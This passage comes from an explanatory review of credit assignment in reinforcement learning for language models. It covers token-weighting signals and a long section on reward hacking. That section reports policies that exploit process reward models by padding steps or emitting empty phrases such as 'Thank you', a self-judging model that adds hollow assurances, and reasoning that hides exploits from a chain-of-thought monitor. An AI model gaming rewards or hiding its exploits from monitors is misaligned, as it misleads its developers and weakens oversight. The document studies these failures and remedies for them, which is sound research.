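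When they selected single tokens in mathematics, keeping those with low entropy did beat random selection. They traced this to numbers, which carry much of the content of a calculation. Numbers tend to have low entropy because the model has few options where a digit is required. Other low-entropy tokens did worse than random ones. In one version, the model also kept the internal states it had computed while reading the full reasoning. To keep 90% of its accuracy on competition problems, it then needed 9% of the text if it was given numbers, 22% if it was given low-entropy tokens, 32% if it was given random tokens and 78% if it was given high-entropy tokens. On science questions, no selection did clearly better than random. The dose in the paracetamol answer is like these numbers, because it carries the content and the model may be almost certain of it.

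None of this rules out forks. Once a model has followed a plan, its text contains the results, so the words that announced the plan may no longer be needed. But the evidence does show that the tokens where the model hesitated can be quite different from the tokens that hold the information. The paper's review of earlier work finds no consensus on what entropy captures. Some researchers read high entropy as a real choice, while others think it may show only that the model was poorly trained for the task. They also disagree on whether low-entropy tokens carry meaning or mostly grammar. Only one of the earlier studies compared its method with random deletion.

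Even the link between entropy and gradient size is disputed. Suppose the model gives the token it writes a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the logits then has a size of about $\varepsilon$, and the entropy is roughly $\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so both shrink as the model becomes more certain. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) derives this relationship and reports that entropy also rose with the size of the full gradient in mathematics and coding models.

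Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Inversion*, report the opposite for reasoning models. The rank correlation between entropy and gradient size was −0.65 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write long reasoning, −0.17 in a related base model, and +0.15 in a version fine-tuned for safety. Yang and colleagues measured only the gradients in the attention layers, adding up each matrix's singular values, whereas Lv and colleagues used the ordinary length of the whole gradient.

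The difference in measures doesn't obviously explain the change of sign. The gradient for any parameter is the logit gradient multiplied by how strongly the logits respond to that parameter. The correlation would reverse only if that response varied between tokens even more than the logit gradient does. Applying both measures to the same reasoning model would help settle the question. Until then, trainers can't assume that high-entropy tokens change such a model most.

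### Whether the weights improve training

Li and colleagues also used their scores as token weights in GRPO. They gave tokens scoring below a threshold a weight under 1 and tokens above it a weight of up to 3, then rescaled the weights to average 1. They compared this with equal credit, with random weights between 0 and 1, and with an earlier method that adds an entropy bonus. The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

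| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| Gradient score | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| Perturbation score | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The three signals rank in the same order for every model, and that order matches their ranking in the recall test. This is the best evidence so far that finding more of the decisive tokens leads to better training. The random weights help rule out the possibility that any uneven weights would work as well. A stricter control would shuffle the perturbation weights among the tokens of each answer, keeping their spread and removing only the information about which token matters.

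The comparison with entropy is harder to interpret because the entropy method uses a different weighting rule. It adds its bonus whether the answer was right or wrong, and it doesn't rescale the result. The 1.2-point difference between entropy and perturbation on the first model could come from the weighting rule instead of the signal.

The weighting rule can matter a great deal. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.8% when every token got equal credit. With the gradient score, it reached 78.1% at a threshold of 0.3 but only 74.2% at 0.7. Accuracy fell to 70.1% when Li and colleagues only suppressed low-scoring tokens. When they only boosted high-scoring tokens, training became unstable and accuracy fell to 61.3%.

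The gains are also small. On a 2025 competition with 30 problems, perturbation weights raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 9.4% to 12.2%, which is less than one extra problem. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so it is unclear how much of the gain another run would reproduce. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters and wrote at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models write on hard problems. Token weights might help more in longer answers, where giving every token equal credit is noisier, or they might help less, because a model that revises its work has more chances to recover from any single token.

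Lv and colleagues tested the method from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which trains only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, on a wider range of tasks. They compared it with training on all tokens for mathematics, code and commonsense questions, using models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and two training algorithms. Selecting by entropy scored higher in six of the 12 comparisons and lower in the other six, and averaged 0.3 points lower overall. In the worst case, mathematics accuracy was 46.4% instead of 49.5%. The original paper's large gains came from models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the method may need larger models.

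Entropy had some use in these runs. When Lv and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all but the highest-entropy fifth of tokens, its mathematics accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 41.1% when they trained on every token.

Their own method, GMTS, ranks tokens by entropy multiplied by the factor that scales each token's update, which is roughly the advantage of the whole answer. Training on the top fifth of tokens by this score beat training on all tokens in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 points on average, but each comparison used only one seed. The score also depends partly on which answer a token is in. In the earlier group of eight paracetamol answers, the two wrong answers have advantages three times as large in magnitude as the six right ones, so at equal entropy their tokens score three times as high. Comparing GMTS with selection by advantage alone would show how much entropy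 adds.

Wang and colleagues instead weighted planning tokens with a method called HICRA, which raises each planning token's advantage by 20% of its absolute value. With a Qwen3 base model of 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 48.7% with HICRA and 44.6% with GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 23.0% and 22.5%. A planning phrase gets 1.2 times the usual credit in a right answer and 0.8 times the usual blame in a wrong one, so training makes such phrases more common even if they don't make success more likely. The gain may therefore come from more varied reasoning and not from crediting the right choice.

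Tuning alone can produce differences of this size. Yang and colleagues built a method that rewards whole answers for showing the reversed link between entropy and gradient size. It averaged 69.4% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for GRPO, but only two of the eight settings they tried beat 67.0%.

### Why a null result can mislead

A failure to beat equal credit can be just as hard to interpret. To save memory, many researchers train models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices. Training changes only these thin matrices, together called the adapter. *ARCA* argues that LoRA can spoil the usual signals, so that an experiment finds no benefit from token weights even if better weights would have helped.

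According to this argument, entropy and surprisal come mostly from the frozen model and reflect little of what the adapter has learned. Policy divergence, which measures how far training has changed a token's log-probability, has a different problem. Under LoRA the changes may be tiny everywhere, and the result then depends on how the trainer turns them into weights. *ARCA* uses

$$w_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \varepsilon}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + \varepsilon)},$$

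where $\alpha_t$ is the signal at token $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three tokens have divergences of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0008. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, their weights are 32.6%, 32.6% and 34.8%, which is almost equal credit. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, they are 10%, 10% and 80%, although training has changed the last token's probability by less than a tenth of one percent.

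Two measures of concentration can detect both problems. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when all tokens have the same weight and close to 1 when a few tokens have nearly all of it. The effective-token ratio is

$$\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2}$$

for weights that sum to 1. It equals 1 for equal weights and $1/T$ if one token has everything. If five tokens in 100 share all the weight equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.95 and the ratio is 0.05. Random weights between 0 and 1, like those in Li and colleagues' control, give about 0.33 and 0.75, so that control is only mildly uneven.

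*ARCA* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH problems for 100 steps and tested it on 200 other problems. All the runs in the table used adapters of the same size.

| Token weights | Gini coefficient | Effective-token ratio | Accuracy | Solved in at least one of four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Surprisal | 0.94 | 0.05 | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drop in entropy after the token | 0.92 | 0.07 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
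| Policy divergence | 0.94 | 0.06 | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Adapter's effect | 0.49 | 0.33 | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The last row shows the paper's proposed replacement. This method runs the model with the adapter on and then off, and gives more weight to tokens where the model's internal state differs more between the two runs.

The three usual signals put most of the weight on a few positions, while the new signal spread it more widely. Equal credit still had the best accuracy. With 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and each method had only one run, so most of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

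The results are weak evidence that LoRA is to blame. The theory allows the weights to become either nearly equal or very concentrated, so it would have fitted both outcomes. The experiment had no full fine-tuning run for comparison, and the signals may be just as concentrated without LoRA. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured a model whose entropy was already very uneven. Concentration also doesn't prove that a signal is wrong. If only a few tokens decide an answer, the ideal weights would be concentrated too. Replacing the heavily weighted tokens, as Li and colleagues did, would show whether they matter.

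Even so, researchers who find no benefit from token weights under LoRA should check how concentrated the weights were and where they fell before concluding that token credit doesn't work.

### Matched budgets and controls

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment to see whether they report the details readers need to judge the results: the choice of baseline, whether methods had equal budgets, ablations (tests that remove one component of a method), added computation and uncertainty. Zhang found gaps in the reporting but didn't rank the methods, because the papers' experiments differ too much. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so the findings may not hold for the field as a whole.

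Two researchers also independently judged which of six obstacles each paper's method addresses, and agreed on 88.5% of 252 judgements. In 32 of the papers, the method addresses the difficulty of checking whether an intermediate step is right. For these, Zhang recommends comparing the substitute score with what happens when the model continues from that step or someone changes it. As evidence that a credit rule improves training, Zhang asks for an ablation of that rule with the same model, data, optimiser and number of sampled runs.

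Li and colleagues come close to this standard, but the methods they compared used different amounts of computation for the same number of answers. Excluding the time spent generating answers, training updates took 1.4 times as long per token with the gradient score as with plain GRPO, and 4.2 times as long with the perturbation score. They didn't test whether GRPO would catch up with the extra time. It might, since in Singh and colleagues' experiments, finer credit lost its lead over GRPO once both had the same training time.

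## How learned scorers fail when a model is trained against them

Sampling extra continuations takes so much compute that many trainers use a learned scorer instead, such as a process reward model. Every learned scorer makes mistakes, and when it supplies the reward, training makes the policy more likely to write whatever the scorer overrates. This is one reason DeepSeek gave up process reward models.

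A scorer can be accurate on ordinary text and still fail when a model is trained against it. Suppose one reasoning step in 1,000 contains the phrase "as is well known", and the scorer gives such steps high marks even when they are wrong. This flaw barely affects the scorer's accuracy on a test set. But if each round of training doubles the odds of the phrase, about half of all steps contain it after ten rounds. The scorer hasn't changed, but much of the text it judges is now a kind it handles badly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For the same reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a scorer's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the answers from the model being trained differ greatly from the benchmark's.

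Random errors also cause trouble, because picking the highest scores favours answers that the scorer happens to overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on this effect. Suppose the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a trainer keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ answers, its score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

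$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is 0.24 for 16 answers and 0.37 for 1,000, so a harder search can produce a larger overestimate.

Scoring every step makes the scorer's mistakes easier to exploit. If the scorer wrongly rewards a phrase, the bonus goes to the step that contains it, so the policy can learn to use the phrase from fewer answers than it would need with a single score for the whole answer. The policy also controls the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward based 40% on the average step score and 60% on a verdict about the whole solution. The policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of steps that were correct, and the reward rose along with the number of steps.

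### High rewards without right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families. They first edited existing solutions to mathematics problems. Some edits changed only the wording, which a good scorer should ignore. Others broke the logic or made the solution no longer fit the question, which a good scorer should penalise. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter model from each family, on a scale from 0 to 1.

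| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Attach the solution to a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers were insensitive to wording, as they should be. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the scorers had opposite blind spots for logic: Skywork reliably detected when a solution belonged to a different question and Qwen mostly didn't, while Qwen detected many of the unfounded assumptions and Skywork penalised them weakly. The averages clearly support the claim about assumptions, but Qwen's average penalty for mismatched questions was larger than Skywork's, so that part of the contrast is doubtful.

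The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, using the process reward model's score as the only reward. They report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4% overall, but the two runs differed. With the smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

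The researchers used new problems from 2025 to test what the Skywork scorer had rewarded. The untrained policy's answers scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's answers without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The other 57% remained after the rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since the policy had learned to solve almost none of its training problems.

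The drop is striking because rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. A test on ordinary text would have made style seem nearly irrelevant to this family of scorers, because the weakness appeared only in text from a model trained to score well.

The experiment covers only one small policy and two families of scorer, and the problems were so hard that the policy had little chance of earning reward by solving them. A stronger policy might have improved its reasoning before it found the tricks, or it might have found them sooner.

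### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

When every step has its own score, the trainer can add the scores up, as is usual in reinforcement learning, or use only the lowest.

Suppose a model answers the paracetamol question in four steps. It states that a tablet contains 500 mg and that the limit is 8 tablets, wrongly calculates that 8 tablets contain 8 g, and concludes that 8 g a day is safe. The table gives invented scores for this answer and three alternatives. The second answer begins with two filler steps, such as "Let's think carefully about the units."

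| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with two filler steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| One filler step and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Padding nearly doubles the sum of the scores and lifts the wrong answer above the correct one. It also raises their average, which is how the policy in *ScalePRM* gained reward. The lowest score stays at 0.1 however much padding the model adds.

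Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE on this idea. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, ordinary training credits step $t$ with the sum of the scores from that step on, $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$. In the padded answer, the first filler step would therefore get the largest credit of all, 3.9. PURE instead gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to the steps after it. In practice it multiplies each score by a weight:

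$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

This is a softmax, like the one in the loss for Anthropic's probe, but it gives the most weight to the lowest scores instead of the highest. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the wrong answer's weighted scores add up to 0.127 without the filler and 0.128 with it.

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on the human step labels from OpenAI's process supervision experiment, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 training steps. The scorer had rated introductory remarks above attempts at a solution, so the model learned to write the remarks without solving the problem. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. When they used the lowest step score instead of the sum, training stayed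 stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%. A model trained only with checks of its final answers reached 48.3% and needed roughly three times as many training steps to match the accuracy of the model trained with the lowest step score.

But using the minimum has a drawback, as the last row of the table shows. A single empty remark contains no mistakes, so its lowest step score can be higher than that of a complete, correct solution. Tiwari and colleagues saw this happen with the Qwen scorer, where the reward was the lowest step score. The policy ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." With the Skywork scorer, which estimates the chance of eventual success, the reward was the score of the last step, and the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The two scorers had learned different tasks, so the minimum may not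 be the only reason for the difference.

PURE ran into the same problem later in training. At about step 270, the scorer's rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer reads from left to right, so it rates a harmless opening remark without access to the text that follows, which may contain no solution.

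A policy can also exploit the choice of baseline. One version of PURE used the average step score of the other answers as a baseline and subtracted it from every step's score, which penalised answers with many steps. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one extremely long step, leaving no separate steps to judge.

### Frequent words and other biases

The biases that a policy might exploit can be hard to spot in long answers, because many features vary at once. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by scoring every possible one-token reply. They used ten open reward models to score each token in the model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst"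 in place of "greatest". Although these models score whole answers, a one-token reply shows how they score a single word.

Frequent words tended to score higher. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model which words are common, and that later training on human preferences doesn't fully remove it. A scorer with this bias might slightly prefer a common drug's name to a rare one's, regardless of which was correct.

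The models also drew finer distinctions among good replies than among bad ones. This makes them poorly suited to judging stakes, which requires telling a harmless mistake from a dangerous one. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking people which answer is better, and never which is worse, may contribute to the problem.

Rankings from different reward models also differed considerably. The researchers used the models to rank more than 7,000 people, things and ideas that volunteers had already ranked on a website. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, and "Sports bra" came first for another. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the volunteers. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but had an average rank of 6,591 among the models, possibly because training against offensive text had led them to give low scores to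 any mention of the group. The size of the gap is uncertain because the volunteers weren't a representative sample and the items were ranked without context. A policy trained against such a scorer could still learn to avoid mentioning some groups of people.

### Rewarding the reasoning itself

Process reward models often score a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), which people and monitoring systems also read for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards reasoning for looking good, the model may learn to leave out what those readers most need to see. OpenAI avoids scoring reasoning for this reason, according to its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026), but it accidentally scored it while training several released models. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative. Anthropic reported a similar accident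 affecting about 8% of reasoning texts, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Keeping the reward off the reasoning may not be enough. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with faulty rewards that looked only at the final answer. The models learned to exploit the faults, but their reasoning mostly kept discussing the task as stated or shrank to a few uninformative words. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits. When the researchers had another model work out what the reward favoured and included that description in half of the training attempts, the monitor flagged 85%, though false alarms increased.

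### Remedies

One remedy is to keep retraining the scorer as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this after every few policy updates, reusing the original human comparisons but giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, where the scorer rated whole answers. But reweighting can't add missing comparisons, so if the original data contain no answers like "Thank you", people have to label some before the scorer can learn that they are worthless.

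Letting the scorer change without new labels may not help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to solve school mathematics problems while acting as its own judge. Its reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with known answers. When training continued, though, the reward kept rising and accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that the answer must be correct, which it accepted when acting as judge.

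Averaging several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose $J$ scorers have errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the average error as

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

Averaging four scorers whose errors are uncorrelated gives a typical error half that of a single scorer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error is still 84% of a single scorer's, and adding more scorers can't reduce it below 77%.

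Comparing the scorers doesn't reveal the errors they share. If all four overrate a phrase by 0.3, they give the same scores as they would if the phrase made the answer 0.3 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases can't be told apart from the scores alone without further assumptions, so finding a shared error requires outside evidence of quality.

Rentschler and Roberts tried an ensemble in the same experiment, averaging the judgements of the model itself and three other models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned to produce empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models with different blind spots, but they didn't test this.

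Checking against real outcomes has the best evidence. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Cheng and colleagues gave PURE known answers for a tenth of its problems, which prevented the late failure and raised the benchmark average from 49.3% to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one 40-problem benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose by only 0.6 points. The evidence that known answers keep training stable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise accuracy.

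How the trainer combines the two rewards also matters. The version of PURE that summed step scores collapsed just as early with known answers as without them. In another run, which doubled the process rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

A stricter method pays for good steps only when the final answer is right. *ReCode* (2025) uses it to train models that write code, with the reward

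$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\, R_{\text{proc}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the code passes its tests, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is the score for the reasoning. In the paracetamol table, the padded wrong answer and the single remark would get no reward for their steps. *What Broke & Why* reports that a similar rule stopped an agent from exploiting rewards for good behaviour, but warns that it fails when correct answers are too rare. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy stayed below 4%, this rule would have withheld the step reward from almost every answer. It also gives no credit for sound steps in a wrong answer, though process supervision is meant partly to reward such steps.

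Trainers can also use step scores early on and then phase them out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos and scored each turn for habits such as inspecting its work. With a fixed weight on these scores, the agent overused the habits, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off before it finished, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three types of task, the agent scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, while the agent trained with outcome rewards alone improved by 0.050.

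All of these checks need outcomes that someone can verify, and verifying them is hardest where mistakes do the most harm. Pharmacists could check a small share of a model's answers about doses, as Rentschler and Roberts supplied 1% of the correct answers. But their experiment used school mathematics, where the same empty phrases raised the score on many problems, so a few known answers could expose them. If a scorer is wrong about one rarely used drug, the checked sample might not include any answers about that drug.
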